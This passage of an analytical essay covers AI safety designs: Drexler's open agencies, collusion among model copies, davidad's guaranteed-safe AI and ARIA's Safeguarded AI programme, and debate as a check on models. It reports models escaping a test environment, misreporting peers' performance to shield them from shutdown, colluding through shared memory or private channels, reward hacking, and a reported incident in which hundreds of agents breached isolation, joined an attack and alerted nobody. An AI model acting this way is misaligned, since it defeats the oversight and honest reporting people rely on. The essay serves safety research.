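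In 2023 he wrote, correctly, that this had happened. Developers routinely train reward models on human preferences, and a language model asked about an outrageous plan can usually explain why people would object.

It is less certain whether such predictors make other systems safe. A predictor that is accurate on ordinary cases can still fail once training selects for outputs that it scores too highly. DeepSeek limited its use of preference-based reward models for this reason. Drexler had also noted in 2019 that a predictor of approval can assess only those consequences of a plan that the agent foresees.

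### People outside the loop

Drexler answered the complaint that people slow everything down, which is also Gwern's first argument, by distinguishing three kinds of human involvement. *Participation* means doing some of the work inside the research process, which can cause delay. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results, and *monitoring* means looking for danger. Drexler argued that people could guide and monitor from outside without holding up the process.

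Suppose a research cycle takes ten hours of AI work and one hour of human review, 11 hours in total. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, its work takes six minutes, but the cycle still takes an hour and six minutes, so research is only ten times as fast. If reviewers work outside the loop, the next cycle can start without them, and research is 110 times as fast as it was originally. Drexler is right that the reviewers then cause no delay, but ten cycles finish in the hour they need to review one, so they can examine only a tenth of the work. To check the rest, they would need to use other AI systems, as Drexler recommended, and trust what those systems reported.

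He also thought fast basic research needed little supervision, because better training methods do not affect the outside world until somebody applies them in a product. This argument is more convincing if the research tools are narrow programs, as he pictured them. But a coding agent that does research also runs programs and reads large amounts of a company's code, and it may use the same underlying model that the company sells. The research process then contains a capable system that can act, which people have reason to supervise before any product appears.

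None of this has been properly tested, because agents are still unreliable on complex work and people remain involved in most research decisions. The hard case would be a company whose research could run much faster without people and whose competitors have already removed them.

### One entity or millions of copies

Barnett's 2023 essay gave Drexler credit for predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then working at OpenAI, replied that this was wrong in the sense that mattered. He argued that everyone had expected advanced AI to copy itself, including those who pictured a single agent taking over the world. In those stories, the copies counted as one agent because they coordinated so well. By that standard, he argued, GPT-4 was closer to a single agent than Drexler's readers would have expected in 2019, because its copies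 had the same memories from training and largely the same values, and showed no sign of splitting into rival factions. Kokotajlo said there were three big companies with three big models instead of a varied economy of services.

Barnett accepted that the copies were alike and that this counted against Drexler, but he denied that they acted as one. GPT-4 answered questions within limits, and its copies made no plans together. Prompts could give them somewhat different values, and generally capable workers can still fill separate roles, as human assistants do. Kokotajlo thought the differences between prompts were too small to set copies against each other. He thought companies sold language models as services because of their business strategy rather than the nature of the models. He expected goals to move increasingly from the prompt into the weights, and offered to make forecasts and compare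 them in two years.

On the direction of the industry, Kokotajlo was right. Within two years companies were training agents end to end, and such training does put more of a system's habits into its weights. Barnett's narrower point also survives. Copies working for different customers do different jobs and ordinarily exchange no messages. Neither fact settles whether the copies would pursue common aims if they had any of their own, which was the possibility that worried Kokotajlo. (Drexler's later proposals include reasons to think that suitable roles would prevent such collusion.)

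The concentration of AI development in a few companies does not contradict Drexler's model. Another participant in this dispute recalled that Drexler could easily imagine the whole system of services running on one floor of DeepMind's offices.

### Drexler's own assessments

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. He admitted that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but defended the model by arguing that general ability makes it easier to fill narrow roles. He conceded that a single system with broad abilities weakened his argument about complexity significantly but not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected and would probably appear, though he still considered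 them less valuable than their builders did. His most worrying update was that a model able to imitate any human character could readily play a power-seeking agent, whether or not it had a rational reason to.

Drexler was more confident by January 2026. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of two years of essays, he wrote that systems with many components had become dominant and orchestration central, and that "agentic" workflows organise work on tasks rather than pursue goals autonomously. He said his framework had anticipated this direction.

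His outside evidence for the first point is a statement by AI researchers at Berkeley that leading results increasingly came from systems with several components. It dates from February 2024, before OpenAI released o1 and began selling trained agents, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards. More recent support is weak. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, predicted that systems combining models, tools and workflows would matter more than the models themselves in 2026, but this is an opinion from a company that sells such systems. METR's comparison of scaffolds suggests that, at least on long software tasks, performance still depends mostly on the model. Orchestration has certainly grown, but in the best-documented case a company trained a model to do it, whereas Drexler's framework relied on structures that people could design and adjust.

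Drexler's point about agentic workflows again depends on what counts as an agent. A research agent that works for half an hour and delivers a report has a task, a budget and an end, so Drexler can call it a service. It also chooses every step from question to report, which is the independence that Ngo and Gwern expected competition to produce. Both descriptions are accurate, and they lead to different predictions only when exceeding a task's bounds would help complete it. Drexler expects optimisation for a bounded task to keep a system within its bounds, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats exceptions such as reward hacking as engineering and governance problems. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a small case on the other side, in which OpenAI's o1 found that part of a test was broken and got out of its test environment to repair it.

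## Open agencies: separating planning, criticism and action

Drexler proposed the open agency as an alternative to the *unitary agent*, a single system that holds goals, makes plans and acts on them itself. When a trained agent leaves its test environment to repair a broken test, the same system has planned, approved and carried out the action. An open agency assigns planning and action to separate systems and leaves approval to people.

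In an open agency, people state a goal in a prompt. Several generative models propose plans, other models criticise and compare them, and people choose one. Agents with fixed budgets and deadlines carry out each part of the plan, while other systems monitor the work so that people can revise the plan. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this to the way institutions sent spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding everything or any one agent controlling the whole effort.

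### Building a factory

Drexler recommends this arrangement for jobs such as building a factory, which require many skills over a long time. He thinks a unitary agent may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as driving a car. Suppose, with invented details, that a company wants a factory to make iron tablets:

1. Brief: the directors ask for a plant that can make two million tablets a day, costs at most $40 million and opens within two years.
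2. Proposals: three models from different developers propose two plans each.
3. Criticism: one critic checks the costs, another checks the building's safety, and a third looks for anything the plans leave out. The third finds that the cheapest plan needs more water than the local river carries in a dry August.
4. Choice: the directors reject that plan, ask for changes to another and approve the revised version.
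5. Action: one agent orders steel and may spend up to $3 million by the end of March. Another books contractors. Neither can alter the design.
6. Monitoring: a separate system compares deliveries, invoices and site surveys with the plan, and reports groundwater where the plan assumed dry soil. The agents stop work on the foundations, the planning models propose alternatives and the directors choose again.

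A unitary agent might deal with the groundwater faster. It could redesign the foundations, take the money from another part of the budget and carry on, and the directors would find out only if the agent told them.

Drexler expects several benefits from the separation. A goal-driven agent may defend its goal against change, while a planning model receives each goal as a new prompt. The plan exists as a document outside the model, and people can correct the project many times instead of having one chance to set an agent's goals. But one reader of his essay pointed out that corporations and totalitarian regimes also have many parts, yet their goals are notoriously hard to change. Developers can also give a unitary agent a budget and a deadline. The benefits therefore depend on details such as whether the directors can stop the project in practice and whether the monitor reports to them or to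 the planners.

### Separate roles, unlimited ability

Ought wanted workers who thought for minutes, and Conjecture wanted systems within the range of human ability. Drexler's design sets neither limit. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a model far better than any human engineer could plan the factory.

The design can therefore still work when model calls are no longer weak and short. A planning model could reason for days and remember all of it, as long as it can only output a plan. Of the six properties of a narrow call, the planner mainly needs limited power to act and readable output. Safety then depends much more on whoever reads that output.

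Drexler argues that plans must at least make sense to the systems that carry them out, and that people can reject a poorly explained plan. But an agent can follow an instruction to fit a particular valve without knowing why the planner chose that valve. To find out, the directors would probably need critics about as capable as the planner.

Choosing among plans also gives people limited control over the result. Choosing one of *n* plans conveys at most log₂ *n* bits of information about what they want, or 2.6 bits for six plans. Another reader calculated that choosing among four billion plans would convey only about 4 bytes, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes, so the models determine the rest. He suggested repeated feedback instead, since each comparison between two plans can add as much as one bit. Choosing the best of 100 plans gives fewer than 7 bits, while 50 successive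 comparisons can give up to 50. In the factory example, the directors' request for changes may therefore matter more than their final choice.

### The case against inevitable collusion

Critics capable enough to judge the planner might also be able to collude with it. Many researchers assumed that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. Drexler disputed this in his 2019 report and again in 2022, listing conditions that make collusion difficult. The table groups these conditions and applies them to the hardest case, in which copies of one trained model fill every role.

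| Condition | Why it hinders collusion | If every role uses the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems, all of which must take part | One system that reports a flaw ends the collusion | All the copies may decide the same way |
| Different models and training | The systems have less in common to coordinate around | Missing |
| Opposed roles | A critic does well by finding faults in the plan | The prompts differ, but any aims in the weights are shared |
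| Few channels of communication | The systems cannot easily make arrangements | Code can still enforce this, though copies may need no messages |
| Single decisions with no memory of earlier dealings | No system can reward or punish another later | Still possible |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | The systems don't know who else is involved | Weaker, because the copies share everything they learned in training |

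Drexler claims that some arrangements of very capable systems would not collude, so an example of one that would collude does not refute him. His argument is a sound reply to anyone who calls collusion inevitable. Another reader objected that developers also need to know how likely collusion is in the systems they would actually build. He thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler agreed that such likelihoods matter.

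Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligent AI, restated the standard objection that it is presumptuous to expect that people can make twenty much smarter entities betray one another if all twenty can do better by cooperating.

Giving the systems opposed roles may not remove their reason to cooperate. Suppose two systems have unrelated long-term aims, and each values gaining control of the world at 1 and failing at 0. If they expose each other, people stay in control and both get 0. If they join forces and toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5. They are rivals, but both gain by colluding. The gain disappears only if each system values the other's victory at −1, because the coin toss is then worth

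½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

Yudkowsky doubted that current training methods could produce systems with exactly opposed goals. He also thought it safer to build one system that thinks only about engineering than several that spend their time thinking about deception.

The calculation assumes that both systems want something from the world beyond their tasks. Drexler rejects that as a general assumption because he treats intelligence as an ability to perform tasks. In his view, a critic can be extremely good at finding faults without wanting control of anything. davidad found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups, but expected two systems in an unconstrained debate to become almost certain to collude as they approached superintelligence.

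### One model in every role

In a later article, Drexler argued that language models can readily play diverse roles. This makes an open agency easier to build, but also makes it tempting to use one model for every role.

Having many critics helps less when they are copies of one another, just as copies weakened the bank's rule of two signatures. Twenty critics that always make the same decision are no more likely to expose a dangerous plan than one.

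Drexler answers that designers should sometimes count all copies of a model as one source of information, and should use different models for opposed roles such as planner and critic. Limiting communication can also prevent copies from coordinating when coordination requires new information. He added that many researchers hope to make a single model trustworthy enough to work alone, which he considers riskier than anything he has proposed.

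### Favouring and shielding other models

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that using copies is risky, although the effects vary widely between models. Some of this research studies models that judge written work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises earlier findings that many models prefer their own output, and that those better at recognising their own text tend to prefer it more strongly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes similar findings for models from the same family, but notes that such comparisons can confuse bias with a real difference in quality.

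*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that the models it tested shared a preference for AI-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that result holds more widely, a critic from another developer would not favour the planner's copies, but it might still prefer an AI's plan to a human engineer's.

Shielding is more serious, because a critic has to report other models' faults. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a working paper from two University of California campuses that Fortune (2026) described in April, reports tests of eight models whose assigned work could lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other model without being told to, for example by misreporting its performance. They did so even when they recognised the other model as uncooperative, and more often when it had been cooperative.

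A later replication with five models confirmed the pattern. The models were about as protective of human employees who might be fired, which suggests that the cause is not a special loyalty among AIs. Being too lenient with everyone would still make a model a poor critic.

### Coordinating without instructions

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) studied coordination by giving copies of a model the same quiz. Each copy had half the answers, and the rules forbade sharing them. The copies could all edit a wiki but could find one another's notes only by choosing the same page title. On average across five models, pairs obtained 17 percent of their missing answers from each other, while groups of 128 obtained 56 percent. The rule against sharing reduced collusion in 8 of 14 models but did not reliably prevent it.

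The result for larger groups seems to contradict Drexler's first condition, but a copy in this game needs to find only one useful page, so partial collusion is enough. If each of 64 copies independently has a 5 percent chance of leaving the answer where another will look, the chance that at least one does so is 96 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). Tan and colleagues cite another experiment in which larger groups coordinated less well because every agent had to pick the same target at once. Adding critics should therefore help when one honest report is enough to stop a plan, but may do harm when any two systems can cause trouble together.

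Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the weighted average for groups that used only one of the two, because the models tended to choose different page titles. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites similar results by Hayler and colleagues, who found that leading models coordinated well with their own copies but poorly with other models.

Shared weights do not guarantee coordination, though. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some models kept failing at simple coordination games, and that performance worsened when models were told in the prompt that the same model was playing both parts. In the quiz, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55 percent of possible cases without the rule and never with it. More capable models did not necessarily collude more.

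Opposed roles look like a weaker safeguard against collusion than Drexler hoped. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents that were supposed to compete in a game formed pacts after the researchers offered them a private channel. Some volunteered to sacrifice themselves for the alliance. An open agency would not offer such a channel, so the result is mainly a reason to restrict communication between agents as well as assign them opposed roles.

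A case from July 2026 shows how badly that restriction can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated during a test that should have isolated them, and that about 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt (2026), a single internal model was the main one involved. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

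These agents did similar tasks and none was assigned to act as a critic, so the incident does not directly test an open agency. It still counts against the hope that somebody in a large group will speak up. One agent judged the activity malicious and declined to join, but its refusal alone did not stop the others.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned whether splitting up AI systems can solve the alignment problem. His *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published in July 2022 before Drexler's open agency essay, replies to an imaginary version of Drexler who proposes separate services. Soares expected such services either to "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", and so be irrelevant, or to include one so generally intelligent that it posed a whole alignment problem by itself. He warned that his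 imaginary opponents might misrepresent the real people.

Drexler answered that the objection confused his services model with his argument about collusion, an argument that does not require limits on intelligence. This deals with the first possibility, because an open agency can use the most intelligent planner available. He deals with the second by accepting that a component may be untrustworthy and relying on the other components to contain it.

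It is uncertain whether the factory's critics can understand the plans they review. Soares discusses a related difficulty with another proposal, in which a second system reports what the first one knows. If the first system suddenly becomes much more capable, the second may no longer understand it. If the second becomes equally capable, developers have to ensure that it remains honest. The same applies to the critics. Using different models reduces the chance that they all fail together, but it doesn't enable any of them to understand a plan that is beyond its abilities.

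Soares also thought that someone else's undivided system would cause a catastrophe before people with divided ones could prevent it. Drexler answered a similar challenge from Yudkowsky by proposing to use capable systems on bounded engineering and planning tasks to build strong defences first. That could work only if the defenders started early enough and governments cooperated, and the design of an open agency cannot ensure either.

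### Roles in deployed systems

Multi-agent products have some of the roles in Drexler's design, but their makers often use the same model for every role. Tan and colleagues say that deployments now run hundreds or thousands of copies of a model at once. The table compares Drexler's design with Moonshot AI's swarm and with Triframe, METR's non-commercial testing scaffold.

| | Open agency | Moonshot AI's swarm | Triframe |
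|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes plans | Several different models | The orchestrator | Several calls to one model |
| Criticises them | Independent critics | No required separate critic | Further calls to the same model |
| Chooses | People | The orchestrator | Code, using the model's ratings |
| Acts | Agents with bounded tasks | Sub-agents with bounded tasks | Code and tools |
| Monitors | Independent systems and people | The orchestrator, with logs for people | The same model, with logs for people |

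The swarm separates action most clearly, while Triframe separates proposals from criticism but uses the same model weights for both. In both systems, people set the original task and the software makes later choices without waiting for them.

People play a larger part in Drexler's small example, travel planning. A user asks for three itineraries, picks one and lets the system make the reservations. This works because a traveller can compare three itineraries in a few minutes and knows which one they prefer. A coding agent can make hundreds of small design decisions in an afternoon, and a programmer who reviewed them all this way would lose much of the time the agent saves. The programmer could approve only the overall plan and let critics from another developer check the rest, but would then have to trust those critics with most of the decisions.

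## Plans checked by proof: the open agency architecture and Safeguarded AI

In December 2022, David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed relying on mathematical proof instead of trusted AI critics. His open agency architecture separates roles much as Drexler's open agency does, but no plan may be carried out until a simple program has checked a proof that the plan is acceptable.

### The 2022 proposal

The architecture works in four steps:

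1. People and AI systems write a formal world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world responds to actions. People must understand it as well as they understand existing science.
2. People write a specification, which defines the unacceptable outcomes in terms of the model and sets a limit on their probability.
3. A powerful AI system searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, together with a proof that the policy meets the specification if the model is right.
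4. A small program checks every step of the proof. The policy runs only if the whole proof holds.

Nobody has to trust or understand the AI system in step 3. davidad accepted that it might be intelligent enough to pose the full alignment problem Soares warned of, and relied on the specification and the check to keep its output safe.

The plan depends on two main hypotheses. One is that scientists can build a model that is accurate about the dangers and still understandable. The other is that a fairly short list of conditions can make catastrophe unlikely, even if it leaves out most of what people value. If either hypothesis was false, davidad expected developers to find out before deployment, so the attempt would waste effort but not cause a disaster.

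### A grid controller with a proof

Suppose a region wants an AI controller to choose which power stations run and when batteries charge. A blackout happens when an unexpected shortfall, such as one caused by a power station failing, exceeds the spare capacity the controller has kept ready.

In the world model, the chance of a shortfall above 30 megawatts is at most 1 in 100,000 in any hour, and the chance of one above 20 megawatts is at most 1 in 2,000. Some things, such as when people will charge their cars, have no reliable probability. The model gives only a range for these, and a proof has to hold for every value in the range. The specification limits the chance of a blackout to 0.05 percent a day.

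Controller A is a neural network with a proof that it always keeps at least 30 megawatts ready. Its chance of a blackout in a day is therefore at most

24 × 0.00001 = 0.00024, or 0.024 percent,

and the checker accepts it. Controller B is cheaper to run because it lets the reserve fall to 20 megawatts for two hours every evening. The best available bound for it is

22 × 0.00001 + 2 × 0.0005 = 0.00122, or 0.122 percent,

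so the checker rejects it. Ordinary testing could easily miss this problem. Even if B really caused blackouts at that rate, it would get through 1,000 simulated days without one about 30 percent of the time.

The checker would also reject a safe controller that came without a proof, so the grid needs a fallback. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for turning the proposal into a research programme, adds a backup controller that performs less well but has stronger guarantees. In this example, the backup might keep 50 megawatts ready at all times. The plan also adds a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model.

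### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 davidad and 16 co-authors, including Stuart Russell, placed the idea in a wider family. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

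| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the system is safe in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

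The grid controller would score 3, 3 and 9. Dalrymple and colleagues require at least level 8 from the verifier for a strong guarantee, which rules out nearly all the testing that AI companies do today. They are more flexible about the other two parts, and critics have focused on those.

### When the model is wrong

A proof about a model guarantees nothing about the world if the model is wrong. If large shortfalls are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, controller A's proof is still valid, but the region has more blackouts than it agreed to. A bad specification causes a similar problem, because the checker cannot detect a danger that the specification omits.

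In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he said the necessary models would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

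Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They reply that a model should include its own uncertainty, and give a simple example. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that is proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

The formula is correct, but the requirement is hard to meet. With hourly steps and ε at 1 in 1,000, the result for one day is 0.999^24, or about 97.6 percent. Doubt about the model can then add as much as 2.4 percentage points of risk, about 100 times what the proof allows for controller A. To keep the total risk below the specified 0.05 percent, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Confirming that from one grid's records would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without an error.

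They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's knowledge could be spread through weights that nobody can read, while the architecture needs a model that people can audit. The paper accepts that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability, especially in models of human behaviour. It proposes describing a set of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

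Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to a hidden one, but it gives less support for calling the result guaranteed.

davidad has since explained that the model does not need to forecast events in detail. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from mid-2026, he said that nobody could use it to predict the weather 15 years ahead. It would instead support proofs of statements such as that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. He expects such models to be feasible because good scientific theories are short, even though good engineering designs can be too complicated for anyone to follow.

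### Problems with only one answer

Human psychology is probably the hardest thing to model in this way. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, one critic asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. The critic anticipated one answer, using such AIs only for tasks with provably unique solutions, and asked what share of valuable work that would cover.

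davidad gave an estimate in the interview. He imagined keeping a superintelligent system in a sealed computer and asking it to design a protective mask. If 1,024 designs meet the specification equally well, the system's choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. People would therefore add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design qualified. The system could then provide that design, with a proof that it was the only answer, or provide nothing.

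He thought tasks that people could specify this precisely produce 5 to 12 percent of GDP. That would be a lot of useful work, but it would exclude most of what companies want from AI. The estimate is a personal guess with no published calculation behind it.

### ARIA's £59 million programme

The proposal received far more money than most of the ideas it competed with. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, made it the basis of a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI and appointed davidad to direct it. Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each aimed at a common doubt:

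- Technical Area 1 would build languages and software for models, specifications and proofs, to answer the doubt that anyone could formally specify safety in the real world.
- Technical Area 2 would adapt leading AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could check. It addressed the doubt that such systems could compete economically.
- Technical Area 3 would put the results to work in places such as power grids and supply chains, because sceptics doubted that anyone would use them.

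The larger aim was political. Dalrymple argued that countries and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards, provided that making unrestricted AI safe took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5 percent of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime.

In November 2025 ARIA halted the second phase of Technical Area 2 shortly before applications closed. davidad explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the required skills "by default", so a dedicated team would add much less. He already thought it more likely than not that he would select none of the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, he quickly agreed to do so.

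The 2024 plan quoted Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason not to build a fixed list of the world's contents into the modelling language. Even so, ARIA set aside £18 million for fine-tuning models, the part of the programme that general progress in AI overtook.

ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of Technical Area 3 in 2026, though existing projects could finish, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. That area was supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to AI than an ordinary chat service. ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.) A safer method of access protects people much less when a dangerous system is also available without it.

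"Falsified" may be slightly too strong. In the podcast interview, davidad still thought the United States and China could agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations. But he no longer expected them to agree to slow down, which the original plan required.

### Fleets of agents and verified software

*Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moved the £18 million into tools and named cybersecurity as the first application. Nora Ammann, who wrote it, had helped run the programme from the start and was by then its director. She describes fleets of AI agents that write software along with proofs that it is correct. She also acknowledges that timely international agreement on the original safeguards has become less likely, and aims to make society more resilient instead.

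In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, formally verified software components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software. Ammann's plan relies on AI to reduce that effort. As evidence of what AI agents can now do, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit by itself, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

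Much of Dickson's objection does not apply to the new direction. A programming language has exact rules, so a model of what a program will do is far easier to write than a model of an economy or a human cell. Hatfield-Dodds had said in his talk that he was broadly in favour of using AI to produce verified software, but that this was no substitute for work on AI safety. That criticism still applies to the new plan, because a proof that a firewall works does not show whether an AI system will manipulate the person using it.

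Most of the evidence is still to come. In mid-2026 davidad described the work on world models as "all theory for now". Useful tools were expected at the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish. A database for storing and checking proofs was at a very early stage.

### davidad's change of view

In April 2026 davidad stepped down as director, became a technical advisor to the programme, and announced a new line of work called Alignment with Awakening. He did not think the old plan had failed technically. He told The Cognitive Revolution that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that every group with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI safely. He considered such an agreement politically impossible once China had begun a serious effort to make its own advanced chip-making equipment. The 5 to 10 years he had originally estimated for the technical work also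 looked too long, because the safeguards were already needed.

He had also become much more hopeful about the AI systems themselves. In davidad and Alfour's *Dialogue*, published in January 2026, he wrote that leading models had "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good". By a *natural abstraction* he meant a concept that very different minds would discover independently, such as integration in mathematics. When he was younger, he had believed that highly intelligent machines would also be wise. He lost that confidence after programs such as AlphaZero mastered games without learning any human values, and regained it in 2025, largely through long conversations with language models.

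In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad put the remaining risk at 5 to 8 percent, which he still found unacceptable. By the time of the podcast, his estimate was below 5 percent. He now expected there to be both good and rogue AI systems, and hoped the good ones would form a coalition strong enough to defend against the rogue ones. Members of the coalition would use proofs to check one another's work.

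He was not optimistic about training that rewards a model for passing tests, which he blamed for the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3, a model he called "a pathological liar". His objection is close to Ought's earlier complaint about outcome supervision. He preferred to have an AI judge score answers according to written principles.

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, disagreed with nearly all of this in the *Dialogue*. He argued that neither people nor language models had found a natural abstraction of good, and pointed out that current models regularly deceive their users. He thought anyone who had found one should be able to settle hard moral questions and solve cooperation problems that democracies still can't solve. He also worried about davidad's method, because he thought that spending more than a thousand hours with language models changes a person's judgment, and he had expected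 davidad to become convinced as a result. He called it irresponsible to bet humanity's future on reasoning so far removed from anything people can test.

davidad agreed that models still deceive people, but attributed this to flawed training and hostile instructions. He predicted that many classic moral confusions would largely dissolve by 2032, which at least gives others something to check. Alfour has the stronger case on the present evidence. davidad himself described part of his evidence as impossible to transfer to anyone else, a much lower standard than the one he had set for AI systems. Even he would not trust current models in critical systems unless they had to use formal verification.

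### Proofs from any source

The checker is the part of the plan that remains after both ARIA's changes and davidad's. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a guarantee does not depend on how developers produced the AI system. A chain of short calls, a trained agent or a swarm could find the proof. Even if that system has hidden aims, the result holds within the model as long as every step of the proof follows.

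This works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A checker can be a few hundred lines of handwritten code, so people can examine it thoroughly and leave the search to a system they don't understand. A proof checker also doesn't need the weak models and separate training that the safety argument for narrow model calls depended on.

A proof checker also gives better training feedback than tests do, because a proof has to cover every possible input, while code can pass tests by recognising them. ARIA therefore hopes that AI companies will use its tools to train their models. Reward hacking would be harder but still possible, because a model could exploit a gap in the specification. For example, if the specification requires only that a firewall stop messages from blocked addresses, a firewall that stops every message would satisfy it.

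Ammann expects this problem to become more important as agents produce more proofs, because people will have to put most of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions behind them. People outside the project will also need to know that a proof applies to the system they are using. Even a correct proof about software can leave out the hardware, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical behaviour.

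## Decomposition as a way to check capable models

A proof checker can verify a proof even when nobody trusts the system that wrote it. Few useful answers come with a formal proof, but people can still break an answer into pieces and judge the pieces, whatever system wrote it.

The ten-call chain for the iron question splits up the work of producing a review. If a trained agent instead writes the review in one long run that nobody follows, a reader can still split the finished review into claims and compare each one with the papers cited for it. Ought's film-review experiment also used decomposition for checking, with each judge assessing one step of an expert's argument. This kind of checking doesn't depend on the agent's internal structure, so it can be used on agents trained end to end. But a reader who confirms every claim learns that this review is sound and very little about what the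 agent will do on its next task.

### Claim by claim

In *claim-by-claim verification*, a checker splits an answer into separate statements and tests each against the evidence. In 2023, Charlie George and Andreas Stuhlmüller applied this method to summaries of academic papers and called it factored verification. Call 10 in the iron review is a cruder version because it reads the whole summary at once.

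The checker's mistakes add up over a long answer. If it wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound claims, a report with 50 sound claims has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm that somebody has to look into.

An answer can also mislead even if every claim in it is true. For example, a review might accurately describe four trials but leave out two that found no benefit. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in debates between people, where dishonest participants made true statements with misleading implications. Their remedy was to let an opponent challenge both the statements and the inference from them to the conclusion.

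### One path through an argument tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that decision determines the reward.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large change to a program, and its opponent objects that one of the functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes a step that relies on a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which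 version the company runs.

A complete defence of the program would be an enormous tree of claims, each depending on others. A debate follows one branch, and the judge rules on the claim at its end. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a game of Go, which gives evidence about who is the better player even though it follows only one path through the possible moves.

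Checking one branch can be enough because the opponent helps choose it, and a perfect opponent leads the debate to a flaw if there is one. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could help a limited judge settle questions whose full justification is far too long for anyone to read. But real debaters have limited computing power and may not know where the flaw is.

### A flaw nobody can find

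Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often exploit *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal error that neither side can locate, even when both know that the conclusion is wrong.

For example, suppose somebody multiplies two huge primes and asks whether the result is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but ordinary computers have no known fast way to find the two factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains it, which is true of nine of them.

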